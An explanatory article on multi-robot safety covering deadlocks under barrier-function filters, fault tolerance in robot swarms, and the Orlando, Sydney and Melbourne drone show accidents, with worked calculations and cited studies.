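With ORCA, too, a robot's first swerve is only half of what is needed to avoid a collision if the other robot doesn't cooperate. The robot swerves further at later updates, but has less distance left each time.

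Robots become overly cautious if they treat every neighbour as uncooperative, but they can collide if they treat an uncooperative obstacle as a cooperative robot. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) describes both errors in connection with an earlier learned method that could not distinguish robots under its control from other obstacles. The paper's simulations also show that caution does not prevent collisions when robots predict their neighbours' movements wrongly. One method tested, model predictive control, planned each robot's movements on the assumption that its neighbours would keep a constant velocity. Nearly all the robots reached their goals, but more of them collided as the group grew. The results were worst when robots could change speed instantly, because the predictions were then least accurate.

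### Ways out of a deadlock

The simplest remedy is a small random push. This can work well for two robots in open space, because the push puts them slightly out of line and the misalignment then grows. Suppose the two head-on robots are 1 m apart and 1 cm out of line, each still with a proposed velocity of 1 m/s towards a distant goal. The filter removes the part of each command that points at the other robot and leaves the small sideways part. The robots slide round each other and are side by side in less than 3 s.

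Grover and colleagues accept that random pushes can break a deadlock, but object that the filter that caused it takes over again afterwards, so the deadlock could recur. A push can also violate the safety condition, because the robots are already at the minimum distance and any push towards the neighbour brings them too close. An engineer can avoid this second problem by adding the push to the task program's proposal before the filter corrects it.

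A push cannot help if the corridor is too narrow for the robots to pass. When they are side by side, their centres must be 1 m apart across the corridor. If there is room for only 0.8 m, they will stay stuck until one of them reverses, even if noise breaks the symmetry.

Under a right-hand rule, each robot steers to its own right when something blocks it, instead of relying on a random push. Two robots that face each other then move to opposite sides of the corridor, so they can run identical software and exchange no messages. But the corridor must be as wide as it is for the random push. Conventions can also cause deadlocks. If robots at a crossing must give way to whoever comes from the right, and four arrive at once from four directions, each waits for another and none can go.

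Grover and colleagues designed a precise version of the passing manoeuvre to end the deadlock. When a robot's command is close to zero and its goal is still some way off, the robots switch to a second program. They circle their common centre, keeping exactly D apart, until they have swapped places, and then drive on to their goals. The researchers proved that two robots will not get stuck again, called the extension to three trivial, and tested both cases on real robots. The manoeuvre needs a clear circle of floor, and every robot in the deadlock has to take part. In their 2019 paper, Grover and colleagues left cases with four or more robots to future work because there are so many possible arrangements.

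Priorities can free the two robots stuck in the narrow corridor. If every robot has a number and the robot with the lower number gives way, one of the two reverses. This works because the two no longer have the same role, which is also why the detour freed one of the two agents at the door in the first section. But the robot that reverses may have others behind it, which must then reverse too. If it has a wall behind it, there may be no command that satisfies all its constraints. And if the robot with the highest number breaks down in the corridor, those that yield to it could wait forever, unless the rule has a time limit.

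The robots also need a way to learn each other's numbers. Grover and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Duhaut and colleagues that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the overall situation. Duhaut's group proposed combining random moves with priorities.

### Filters learned from simulation

It is hard to write a good barrier function by hand for drones and other machines with complicated dynamics and limited motors. Zhang's group therefore trained two neural networks together, one that calculates h and one that controls the robot. Training uses information about all the robots, but afterwards each robot runs its own copy and uses only what it senses nearby. The networks can handle any number of neighbours, so the group could train them with 8 simulated robots and test them with up to 1,024.

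They measured the share of robots that never collided (the safety rate), the share that reached their goals (the reaching rate), and the share that did both (the success rate).

| Test of GCBF+ | Result |
|---|---|
| 256 or 1,024 simulated robots, 128 obstacles | over 98% success |
| Simulated drones with realistic dynamics | over 55% success, against under 10% for the previous version |
| More than 1,000 simulated robots, overall claim | over 80% safety |
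| 6 real drones swapping places, 32 trials | no collisions |

The safety figures are rates for individual robots. For someone operating the whole group, a safety rate of 80% among 1,024 robots means that about 200 of them collide. In the simulation, robots keep driving after they collide, but in a real swarm they could become obstacles for the rest.

As Zhang and colleagues put more robots into the same area, the reaching rate of GCBF+ fell. They suggest that the robots were running into deadlocks, which become more frequent at high density and which GCBF+ leaves to a simple goal-seeking program that cannot resolve them. InforMARL, a competing method that learns by trial and error and is rewarded for each robot that arrives, kept its reaching rate near 100%, but its safety rate fell considerably. It had learned to leave the direct route to get past other robots, which led to more collisions.

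The constant that limits how fast h may fall produces the same trade-off. At 0.01, fewer robots reached their goals, and at 100, more collided. Values between 0.1 and 10 made little difference to GCBF+. A handwritten barrier function was more sensitive to the constant. At 0.1 it was about as safe as GCBF+, but many robots did not reach their goals, and at higher values the filter's commands exceeded what the motors could deliver.

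Learning also weakens the guarantee. Zhang's group proved that a single valid barrier function of their type can keep any number of robots safe. They did not prove that the trained network is such a function, and they consider this difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally. The theorem also holds only if every neighbour satisfies its own share of the condition, which the training encourages by giving all the robots the same policy.

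Work from 2025 treats deadlock as a separate problem that the learned policy need not solve alone. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) lets robots navigate with a learned decentralised policy and, when they block one another, calls a path planner to coordinate the routes of robots in a small area, such as a doorway or crossing. The planner acts as a temporary leader there. The framework depends on detecting the deadlock and choosing a large enough area, and the paper leaves adaptive versions of both steps to future work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on robots in warehouses and similar sites, identifies a gap in how existing planning methods handle deadlock and instead applies learning to the deadlock itself.

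Deadlock also remains an open research problem for methods that don't use learning. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) builds deadlock resolution into the robots' ordinary control. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of how robots get past one another in tight places such as doorways, cites it and three other papers from 2024 and 2025 with "deadlock" in their titles.

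### When standing still is dangerous

For many ground robots, a deadlock is a nuisance that staff can clear. Under passive safety, which Mitsch and colleagues proved for their robots, a stationary robot is safe by definition. That definition is reasonable only if the robot can safely wait and nobody needs the space.

A hovering drone cannot wait for long. If it has 8 minutes of charge left and needs 3 minutes to fly back, a deadlock that lasts more than 5 minutes forces it to land somewhere else. If the drones took off together with full batteries, the others in the deadlock will run out at about the same time, and several will have to land close to one another even though h has never been negative.

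Deadlocked robots also stand or hover exactly at the minimum distance D, so a gust of wind or a small position error is enough to bring them too close. Whether they then touch depends on how much margin the engineer included in D.

Ground robots that get stuck often endanger people whom the barrier function does not account for. Two delivery robots that meet in a doorway can keep a safe distance from each other while blocking the only exit from a burning building. Stuck robots also obstruct the robots behind them, which makes the area more crowded and further deadlocks more likely.

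A rule that no robot may stop in a doorway can leave the filter with no permissible command. If other robots stand in front of and behind a robot in the doorway, the rule requires it to move while its distance constraints forbid it. It is safer to keep a robot from entering the doorway until the far side is clear, but the robot must then be able to see the far side or receive messages from the robots there.

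Each robot can detect that it has stopped making progress by comparing what its task program commands with what the filter allows. But the comparison would look the same if the robot were waiting for a pedestrian to pass. A time limit is usually used to tell a stuck robot from a waiting one. For the drone in the example, that limit plus the time to escape must be less than 5 minutes.

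## A partly broken robot that holds back a whole swarm

In the examples so far, every robot worked as intended. A group can also get into trouble because one robot breaks down, and the damage then depends partly on how the healthy robots react. Two studies give reasons to doubt that swarms cope with breakdowns as well as engineers have often expected. They expected this because swarms have robots to spare and no leader to lose. In both studies, the robots stay together and drift as a group towards a beacon. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, worked out what each possible fault would do to a swarm that communicates by radio. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, deliberately broke robots in a swarm of ten that sense one another by infrared.

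### Rules for staying together

The radio swarm is meant to find a target, such as an oil spill, and surround it. No robot knows its own position or anyone else's. Each follows these rules:

1. Drive forward, and steer away from anything close.
2. Regularly broadcast an "I am here" message that lists the robots you can currently hear.
3. If you lose contact with a robot, count how many of your remaining neighbours still hear it. If the number is no higher than a threshold β, normally 2 or 3, turn round, because you are probably leaving the group.
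4. When your number of contacts rises again, pick a new direction at random.
5. While you can see the beacon, set β to infinity, so that you turn round whenever you lose any contact.

Suppose β is 2 and robot A loses contact with robot B. A turns round if two of its neighbours still hear B, but drives on if three do.

Only some of the robots can see the beacon at any time. The robots that see it follow the stricter fifth rule while the rest follow the third, and this difference in movement carries the whole group towards the beacon.

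The infrared swarm uses simpler rules. Its robots are e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots that flash so the others can detect them. A robot steers away from neighbours that come too close. If it hasn't had to do this for 2.5 s, it turns towards its estimate of the group's centre. Robots lit by the beacon keep slightly more distance than robots in the shadow of others. Those at the front therefore turn away early from the robots behind them and move towards the beacon. The rest follow because they keep turning towards the group. A robot can't find the beacon on its own because its beacon sensor registers only "lit" or "not lit". Bjerknes and Winfield found that the swarm needs at least five robots to move towards the beacon. Ten robots moved at about 12 cm a minute.

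### Six faults and their effects

Winfield and Nembrini used *failure mode and effect analysis*, in which engineers list every fault they can think of and work out the consequences of each. They considered faults in one robot or a small share of the swarm, which they cautiously put at under 5%.

| What fails in the robot | Effect on the radio swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot stands still but keeps broadcasting, and can anchor the group |
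| Radio | The robot wanders off and is lost |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the target |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control software | At worst, the same as a motor fault |
| Everything | The robot becomes a stationary obstacle |

A robot with dead motors is worse for the group than one that has failed completely, because its neighbours still count it as a member. When the group moves on, the robots nearest to it lose contact with it, find that few others still receive its signal, and turn back, which would be the right reaction if they had strayed themselves. A robot with no power sends no signal, so its neighbours may turn back once when the signal disappears, but after that they steer around it.

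The researchers checked the six faults against five group behaviours, such as staying together and moving to the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects, so they called the swarm robust. But this count gives every combination the same weight. The researchers expect the motor drive to be the least reliable part of the robot, and all six serious combinations affect the group's ability to travel, which it needs to reach its target.

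### Trials with ten robots

Bjerknes and Winfield measured the *self-repair time*, which runs from the moment a robot's motors stop until the last robot in the moving group is clear of it. They did ten runs for each case. The baseline is the time the group would need to pass a broken robot that did not slow it down.

| Broken robots | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
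| One, complete failure | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two, complete failure | 453 s | 172 s |
| One, motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two, motors only | 1,279 s | group reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs |

With ten runs per case, the 59 s difference between the baseline and one complete failure could easily be due to chance, but the 492 s difference between a complete failure and a motor failure is too large for that.

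With two motor failures, the swarm broke down entirely in four runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. When three stayed, only five robots were left to travel on, the minimum needed for the drift to work.

### Two opposite answers about redundancy

Suppose a swarm of n robots works as long as any k of them do. If each robot still works with probability r, the swarm's reliability is the chance that at least k survive:

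R = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from n. Bjerknes and Winfield took k = 5 and a mean time before failure of 8 hours, a figure that Carlson and Murphy had obtained by tracking 13 robots for two years. For ten robots, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300. With twenty robots, reliability after 300 minutes is 99.8%, so in this model spare robots help a great deal.

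Suppose that one robot whose motors have failed but which still sends signals is enough to anchor the group permanently. If each of n robots independently has a probability q of failing in this way, the chance that none does is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1%, that chance is about 90% for 10 robots but only 37% for 100.

Winfield and Nembrini combined the two effects in the formula

R = (1 − p₁)ⁿ − p₆ⁿ,

where p₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail and p₆ the probability that it fails completely. The first term is the chance that there is no anchor, and the second subtracts the chance that every robot is dead. With p₁ = 0.1% and p₆ = 10%, reliability is highest for a swarm of three or four robots. They attach a health warning to this result, since a swarm that small could not produce the behaviour they want. Its use is to show how much depends on preventing motor faults. Millard (2016), in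 *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise concludes that adding robots does not solve the problems that partly failed ones cause.

### How pulling free changes the calculation

The formula (1 − q)ⁿ is too pessimistic for the infrared swarm, because that swarm always escaped a single partly broken robot in the trials. Whether it gets stuck depends on how many robots fail before the group has moved away from the earlier failures.

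A larger swarm takes longer to pull free of a failed robot. The speed of a swarm of n robots falls in proportion to 1/√n, and its diameter grows in proportion to √n. Because a robot can fail anywhere in the group, the group must travel half its diameter on average to get clear, so the time needed grows in proportion to n. From the 879 s for ten robots, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated a self-repair time of about 88 s per robot in the swarm. They also assumed, based on the trials, that the group can pull free as long as no more than 10% of its robots have failed. Their model then gives the following figures.

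| Robots | Time to pull free | Expected failures in that time | Failures the group can tolerate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 146 min | 26 | 10 | below 0.1% |

Ten robots have only a 74% chance of running for 15 minutes without a failure. If the swarm can escape from one anchor, its reliability rises to 97%. At 40 robots, escape takes so long that new failures tend to occur faster than the group can leave the old ones behind. Swarms can be larger if their robots are more reliable. Bjerknes and Winfield found that with a mean time before failure of 24 hours, a swarm can have 70 robots, instead of 20, before its reliability drops to 90%.

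The exact numbers are uncertain. The 8-hour figure covers failures of every kind, but the model treats each one as a motor failure that leaves the robot's signals working, which makes the swarm look worse than it is. The 10% tolerance comes from trials with ten robots and may not hold for a hundred. But swarm size would still have a limit if these figures changed. Even if the swarm kept the same speed at every size, the time to pull free would grow in proportion to √n, and the expected share of failed robots would pass 10% at about 120 robots instead of about 35.

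Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that larger swarms need more reliable robots, active measures against failed ones, or both, and they were surprised to find this true of swarms with fewer than a hundred robots. They limited the claim to tasks that no robot can do alone. They also argued that one counterexample is enough to disprove the assumption that all swarms are robust and scalable. This is correct, but one counterexample is little evidence of how common anchoring is in other swarms.

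Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, found a similar weakness in a simulated warehouse where 25 robots had to deliver requested items in a fixed order. Without faults, the robots delivered 39 items in 500 s. When two robots could not deliver, the total fell to 15, because the others had to wait for the next item in the sequence. A swarm of 23 healthy robots delivered 35, so removing the two faulty robots would have done far less harm than leaving them in. Other faults had little effect. For example, the swarm still delivered 40 items when three robots could not communicate.

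### The fault and the reaction to it

Anchoring starts with an ordinary fault in one robot, whose wheels don't turn when its motors receive a command. A check of that robot can detect the fault. The interaction hazard comes from how the healthy robots respond. On a test bench, the broken robot looks harmless because it stands still and sends correct signals. A healthy robot tested with a few working neighbours correctly turns back when it loses contact. The group gets stuck only when healthy robots work alongside the broken one, because they turn back whenever they lose contact with it.

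Anchoring is a liveness failure, since the robots neither collide nor break any distance limit. Whether it is dangerous depends on the task. For example, if the swarm is on its way to contain an oil spill, the oil keeps spreading while the robots circle their broken neighbour and use up their batteries.

A robot that detects that its own motors have failed could switch off its transmitter, turning a partial failure into a complete one. By Bjerknes and Winfield's measurements, that would cut the self-repair time by more than half. But a robot with faulty control software may not be able to diagnose itself, so its neighbours may have to diagnose it.

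### Neighbours as fault detectors

The simplest method is for every robot to send a regular sign of life and for its neighbours to treat silence as a fault. This misses the anchoring robot, which never falls silent. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, therefore had robots judge one another by their behaviour, in three steps:

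1. Each robot watches its neighbours for 10 s and answers six yes-or-no questions about each. Two concern the neighbour's surroundings, such as whether it had another robot within 15 cm for most of that time. Two concern its movement, including how far it travelled, and two concern how it reacts to events. Robots nearby compare their answers and adopt the majority's.
2. Each robot classifies the resulting patterns as normal or abnormal, using an algorithm modelled on the regulation of immune cells. It learns what is normal during operation, from the patterns that are common in the group.
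3. The robots vote, and they settle on a shared verdict once more than five votes are in.

A robot with dead motors would stand out because it covers no distance while the others move. In detailed simulations of 20 e-pucks, Tarapore and colleagues report timely detection and a low rate of false alarms. The method can be tuned to detect faults sooner with more false alarms, or later with fewer.

Even a low error rate can be too high, because the robots judge each other so often. Suppose seven neighbours vote on each robot, and each neighbour wrongly judges a healthy robot faulty 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.27% of votes. A swarm of 20 robots that votes on each one every 10 s holds 7,200 votes an hour, which produces about 20 false alarms. If each robot's mean time before failure is 8 hours, the swarm has only two or three real failures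 in that hour. If every alarm led to a shutdown, most of the healthy robots would be shut down within the hour.

If errors were independent, acting only after two bad verdicts in a row would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would add a 10 s delay. In practice the errors are not independent, because a healthy robot squeezing through a gap may look odd to all its neighbours at once, and for as long as the manoeuvre lasts.

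### When all the robots misbehave alike

A detector that learns normal behaviour from the group can find a robot that differs from the others, but it cannot determine whether the others are healthy. If dust slows every robot equally, none stands out, and if it slows most of them, the few healthy ones look abnormal.

The mathematics of a more recent detector makes this explicit. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, studied robots that wear out gradually. The detector records patterns of speed, turning and power use, gives each pattern a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes 1. Leaving out a term for faults it has met before, a motor pattern's score changes at the rate

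c[m₀ − 0.24(m₁ + m₂ + …)] − 0.3,

where c is a constant, m₀ measures how closely the pattern matches the robot's own recent behaviour, and m₁, m₂ and so on measure how closely it matches each of the other robots. If nobody else behaves that way, the score can rise. If five other robots match the pattern as well as the robot itself does, the bracket becomes m₀(1 − 5 × 0.24), which is negative, so the score falls however badly all six are driving.

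The omitted term raises the score of patterns that resemble known faults, and O'Keeffe supplied the detector with 101 such patterns for the motors. This helps with familiar faults, but the term increases only the robot's own contribution, while the amount subtracted grows with every other robot that behaves the same way. The detector also needs at least five robots to work reliably.

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argue in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that swarms have no common-mode failure point because they have no chain of command. But identical robots share their design and usually their software. One bad update can change them all on the same day, and a detector that compares them with one another would miss the change.

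### Fixed standards and early repair

Detecting a shared fault requires a standard that does not shift with the group. One option is to monitor a stated group property, such as "the swarm gets closer to the beacon every ten minutes". Another, which Tarapore and colleagues attribute to Millard's group, is for each robot to simulate how its neighbours should behave and compare that with what they do. This can reveal that every robot is too slow, but if the error is in the shared software, a simulation that runs the same software will predict the same mistake.

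In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe and Millard, 2023), each robot monitors its power consumption and returns for maintenance if the median of its last 50 readings exceeds a fixed limit. As dirt builds up in a motor, the motor first draws more power to keep its speed and only later slows down. In the paper's model, power use roughly doubles before the robot's movement noticeably suffers. For the sensors, each robot checks whether neighbours within 2 m confirm that they have received its signal.

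They tested this with five simulated robots that dug a tunnel for 15 minutes, in ten runs with random wear. Without the system, 9 of the 50 robots ran out of power and were stranded. With it, none were, and the swarm dug almost as much as one without wear but used nearly twice as much power. The system was also late to detect worn digging tools, because a robot measures their power use only while digging and spends most of its time on other things. O'Keeffe and Millard suggest periodic tests of parts that are seldom used. They had no physical digging robots to test, and they acknowledge that their simple models of wear and power use would need changes before the system could work on real robots.

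O'Keeffe's 2025 study compared early repair with shutting down faulty robots, using simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots that fetched items and returned them to a base. Early repair performed as well as shutdown or better in almost all cases, even though the comparison favoured shutdown in one respect. The simulation replaced every robot that was shut down, but not robots that broke down on their way to maintenance. False alarms also do less harm with early repair, because a healthy robot loses only the time it takes to visit the base.

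Some faults happen without warning, as when a robot gets stuck on an obstacle. Shutting the robot down stops its signals from anchoring the others, but its body stays where it is. In one version of O'Keeffe's arena, three corridors, each 2 m wide, lay between the base and the items. Robots shut down in the corridors sometimes blocked them completely.

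## Drone shows in Orlando and Sydney

A ground robot that shuts down stays where it is, but a drone has to land or fall, and other drones may be underneath it. At a drone light show, hundreds of small, lit drones fly close together near a crowd to form moving pictures in the night sky. In Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, dozens fell and one badly injured a child. In Sydney in May 2026, 89 came down in and around the harbour.

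### One plan, many separate flights

*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on a 2023 accident in Melbourne, describes how a drone show works. Designers plan every flight path on a computer. Ground software then loads onto each drone its own list of *waypoints*, the places it must reach and the time it must reach each one. After take-off, each drone follows its list independently. The Melbourne drones were meant to stay about 1.5 m apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another.

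To stay apart, the drones needed compatible flight paths, a shared clock and a shared position reference. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which is more than the gap between two drones. The drones therefore used real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning, in which a stationary receiver near the launch site supplied corrections that reduced the error to centimetres.

The drone shows are not leaderless systems, and a pilot at a ground station can send commands to the whole fleet during a show. In the air, though, no drone reacts to its neighbours. Each drone can check whether it is on its own path, which is a local property, but whether any two drones touch is a global property of the fleet.

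If two neighbouring drones are off their intended positions by the vectors e₁ and e₂, the gap between them changes by e₁ − e₂. If the shared position reference is wrong by 5 m, both drones move 5 m the same way and stay 1.5 m apart. Such an error can bring the whole show closer to the audience, but drones can collide with each other only if their errors differ.

Small position errors can cause a collision. The Melbourne software showed a "too far" warning once a drone was more than 0.8 m from its target. The drones were 36 cm wide, so two neighbours with centres 1.5 m apart would collide without triggering the warning if each drifted 0.6 m towards the other.

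### The last minutes before the Orlando launch

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements set out 500 drones beside Lake Eola in Orlando for a holiday show. Each weighed about 1 kg. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the preparations:

1. About five drones did not accept the launch data.
2. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before the show all 500 drones were on the network.
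3. The crew restarted the whole fleet's software to bring the drones into "show ready" mode.
4. All systems then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed.
5. The crew armed the remaining drones and started the countdown.

The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. Investigators found that the system had never sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. As the drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, some collided and fell.

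The green status evidently did not confirm that a drone had received the final file. It also did not show the crew whether the 498 drones' paths were compatible.

### Why the paths crossed

The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. According to *NTSB* (2026), an account of the report by the Orlando radio station WDBO, the centre point entered for the show was about 5 m from the intended location. The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over the drones' actual position.

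The 5 m error changed which drone flew which path. It would not have caused collisions if it had moved every drone equally. A simple matching rule shows how such an error can change the assignments, though the real software may work differently. Suppose ten drones stand in a row, 1 m apart, at 1 to 10 m, and the software gives each the nearest free path. If the centre is 5 m off, the paths start at 6 to 15 m. The drones at 6 to 10 m are already at the start of a path and take it. The drones at 1 to 5 m get the paths that start at 11 to 15 m and must fly past the other five. Every drone has a usable path, and the paths would be safe if the drones began in the right places.

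The final report also found that when someone adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. WDBO does not say whether the other two were the ones the crew had removed before takeoff. If they did fly, they could have started some of the collisions, but the crossing paths affected more drones.

The preliminary report emphasises the unsent file, while the final report emphasises the misplaced centre. The two findings can both be correct if the drones flew paths calculated for an earlier position of the show.

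Sources also differ slightly on how many drones were lost. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) says that the pilot lost control of 43. The NTSB's preliminary count is about 48, of which the operator recovered 42, the police recovered one, and five were believed to be in the lake.

### How one drone reached the audience

One of the falling drones hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 reports that this drone had been in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 m, hovered briefly, and started to descend after its sensors registered an impact. Its top speed before it crossed the *geofence*, the virtual boundary of the flight area, was 106 km/h. Its last recorded speed was about 72 km/h.

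Two mistakes had moved the geofence towards the audience. The show's heading was wrong by about 7°, which put it about 18 m (59 feet) closer to the spectators. A 7° turn moves a point 150 m from the pivot by about that distance. Sky Elements had also reduced its geofence buffer from 5 m to 1 m twelve days before the show, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The larger buffer was less safe because it put the fence further out.

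At 106 km/h, a drone covers the extra 4 m in 0.14 s and the 18 m in about 0.6 s. The wrong heading therefore mattered more than the old buffer, although the boy might have been hit even with both settings correct, because a drone that loses power at the fence keeps moving past it.

### Human error and interaction

If the pilot had made the same mistakes with a single drone, it would have flown its path too close to the audience and then landed. The wrong heading and the outdated geofence were human errors that reduced the safety margin for any number of drones. The collisions that made drones fall also began with a human error, but they required at least two drones whose paths crossed.

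A better check of each drone might have revealed the problem that the green lights did not. In the row of ten, five drones stand 10 m from the start of their paths. Software could detect this before take-off by comparing each drone's position with its first waypoint. Comparing the settings on all 500 drones would have found the two that missed the update, but not the wrong centre, because the other 498 agreed on it. The fault detectors in the previous section likewise cannot find a fault that most of the swarm shares. Finding the wrong centre requires comparing the plan with the actual launch site. WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for an independent person to verify such settings.

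After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show continue. He told investigators that this was the safest choice, given the steps needed to pause the show, the difficulty of recovering drones in mid-air and the paths they were following. About 450 drones flew the rest of the misaligned show near the audience and landed safely. That outcome is consistent with his judgement but doesn't show that a pause would have been worse.

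The pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years. According to FOX 35, he said with regret that another 5 to 10 minutes before take-off and one more run through the checklist might have changed the outcome.

Sky Elements accepted the findings and said that the crew had not followed its procedures that night. It now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. In January 2026 the company backed a new industry association with common standards. Sky Elements' *Drone Light Show Alliance Launches First Industry Standards for Safe, Compliant Operations* (2026) says that the company tests its ground control system for faults after every firmware update and publishes the results. It adds that US regulators now let a second certified person do the verification remotely. That person can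 catch a mistyped number, but needs reliable data on where the drones are standing to check the centre.

### Sydney: 89 drones come down

The Sydney accident began after take-off with a change that affected many drones at once. The Vivid Sydney festival had planned 22 shows with around 1,000 drones over Cockle Bay, part of Darling Harbour. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 drones fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk during the 7.30 pm show on 25 May 2026. Nobody was injured.

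The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. In the statement quoted by LBC (2026), it said that some drones began failsafe landings because of "compromised positional accuracy". Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet* reports the company as saying that the pilots sent a stop command that held the fleet still in the air, assessed the situation, and then sent the unaffected drones home. *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) quotes an online witness who described a similar sequence, in which the drones flashed in several colours, froze for about five minutes and then returned to base.

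Accounts differ on where the drones fell. Skymagic said none crossed the show's safety boundary, and the organisers said that, to their knowledge, none landed outside the planned exclusion zone. But a harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* said drones looked "well and truly outside their flying zones" and fell within metres of people he was with. Another worker said drones nearly hit staff on the marina wharf.

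Both sides could be partly right. An exclusion zone is larger than the drones' planned flying area, so a drone can leave that area and still land inside the zone. But the zone exists to keep people away from falling drones. If some fell within metres of workers, either the workers were inside the zone or its edge was very close to them. Tomlin adds that about 100 of the drones reportedly carried pyrotechnics, which would make a landing near people more dangerous.

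The drones' flight logs should show where they came down. ATSB (2026) lists the accident as a collision with terrain and a data-link occurrence, and expects to complete its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. Until then, only the operator's account supports the explanation of a radio change.

### A position reference that fails for many drones at once

A shared cause is far more likely than independent faults to explain the loss of 89 drones in Sydney. Even if each of 1,000 drones independently had a 1% chance of failing during a show, only about 10 would fail on average, and 89 failures would almost never happen.

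If drones receive position corrections over a wireless network, radio problems can cause position errors. Without the corrections, the error in a drone's position estimate may grow from centimetres to metres, while its neighbour is only 1.5 m away. It is therefore reasonable for a drone that detects this problem to leave the show.

Checks before take-off can pass because GPS is still working at that point. In FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart*, Mathew Quinn, chief executive of Great Lakes Drone Co., describes a show where every drone had signals from 28 to 32 satellites before take-off. Several then lost GPS in flight and went into emergency landing. The operator recovered 145 of the 200 drones and left 55 to land in a lake. Quinn said that the affected drones could still receive commands but "didn't know where they were". They should have returned to their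 launch point after a signal disruption, but a drone cannot navigate there without knowing its own position.

### Melbourne: wind and a mixture of fallbacks

The Melbourne accident of 14 July 2023 is the best-documented case of fallbacks spreading through a fleet. The show's 500 drones could handle wind of up to 29 km/h. The crew recorded 22 to 26 km/h at ground level in the 40 minutes before launch, but nobody measured the wind at show height, which was more than twice the limit over the harbour. The ground software displayed the wind speed that the drones were encountering, but the crew did not know about the display, and it gave no alarm.

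Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the software listed 45 drones as out of position, and it listed another 78 in the next half minute. The fleet still moved towards the show area automatically, and within 30 seconds more than half the drones had errors. The same wind pushed drones off their paths by different amounts, so they collided.

The pilot's first command to hold position failed because no drones had been selected on the screen. The second reached all the drones still connected. The emergency procedures required the pilot to send each faulty drone home individually and, if that failed, fly it back by hand. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time and now faced up to ten. In one 20-second period the ground station lost contact with almost 400 drones. Many were holding position, some were returning and others were landing where they were. Seven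 of the drones still connected were trying to continue the show. In all, 427 drones ended up in the water.

The operator now flies individual drones to measure the wind in the show area before launch. A test with a single drone can reveal this group hazard because the whole fleet will fly in the same wind, but it would not show how the drones interact once the wind has pushed them off their paths.

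### Landing through a formation

The modes available in Melbourne each solved a problem for one drone, but each needed something that a group accident could take away.

| Mode | What the drone does | What it needs to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Hovers at one point | An accurate position and enough thrust for the wind |
| Return to launch | Flies back above the launch site | An accurate position and a clear route |
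| Land | Descends where it is | Clear space below |
| Motors off | Falls | Clear space below |

Landing is attractive because a drone can do it without knowing exactly where it is, but these drones cannot detect what is below them. Suppose 1,000 drones hover at random places in a picture 150 m wide and 10 m deep, and one descends from halfway up, with 500 others below it. It hits another drone if their centres pass within 0.4 m, so it needs a clear circle of about 0.5 m². Seen from above, the picture covers 1,500 m². The expected number of collisions is therefore 500 × 0.5/1,500, or about 0.17, which gives the drone roughly an 85% chance of reaching the ground without a collision.

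If 50 drones land from random heights, the expected number of collisions rises to about 8, and the chance that all 50 land without a collision is about 1 in 4,000. Each drone they hit may then fall through the ones below it. The drones in a real picture are not randomly placed, which can make the risk lower or higher. In a vertical stack, for example, a landing drone would always hit the one beneath it.

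These collisions occur because some drones land while others stay, so the danger comes from differences between neighbours, as it does with the position errors. All 1,000 drones could hover accurately, or descend straight down at the same speed, without colliding, although the operator would lose the fleet if it descended over water. In Melbourne, some drones hovered while others returned, landed or continued the show.

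In Sydney, the stop command meant that the landing drones had to descend past stationary ones. The drones may not have hit each other, since the ATSB's summary mentions collisions with water and ground but none between drones.

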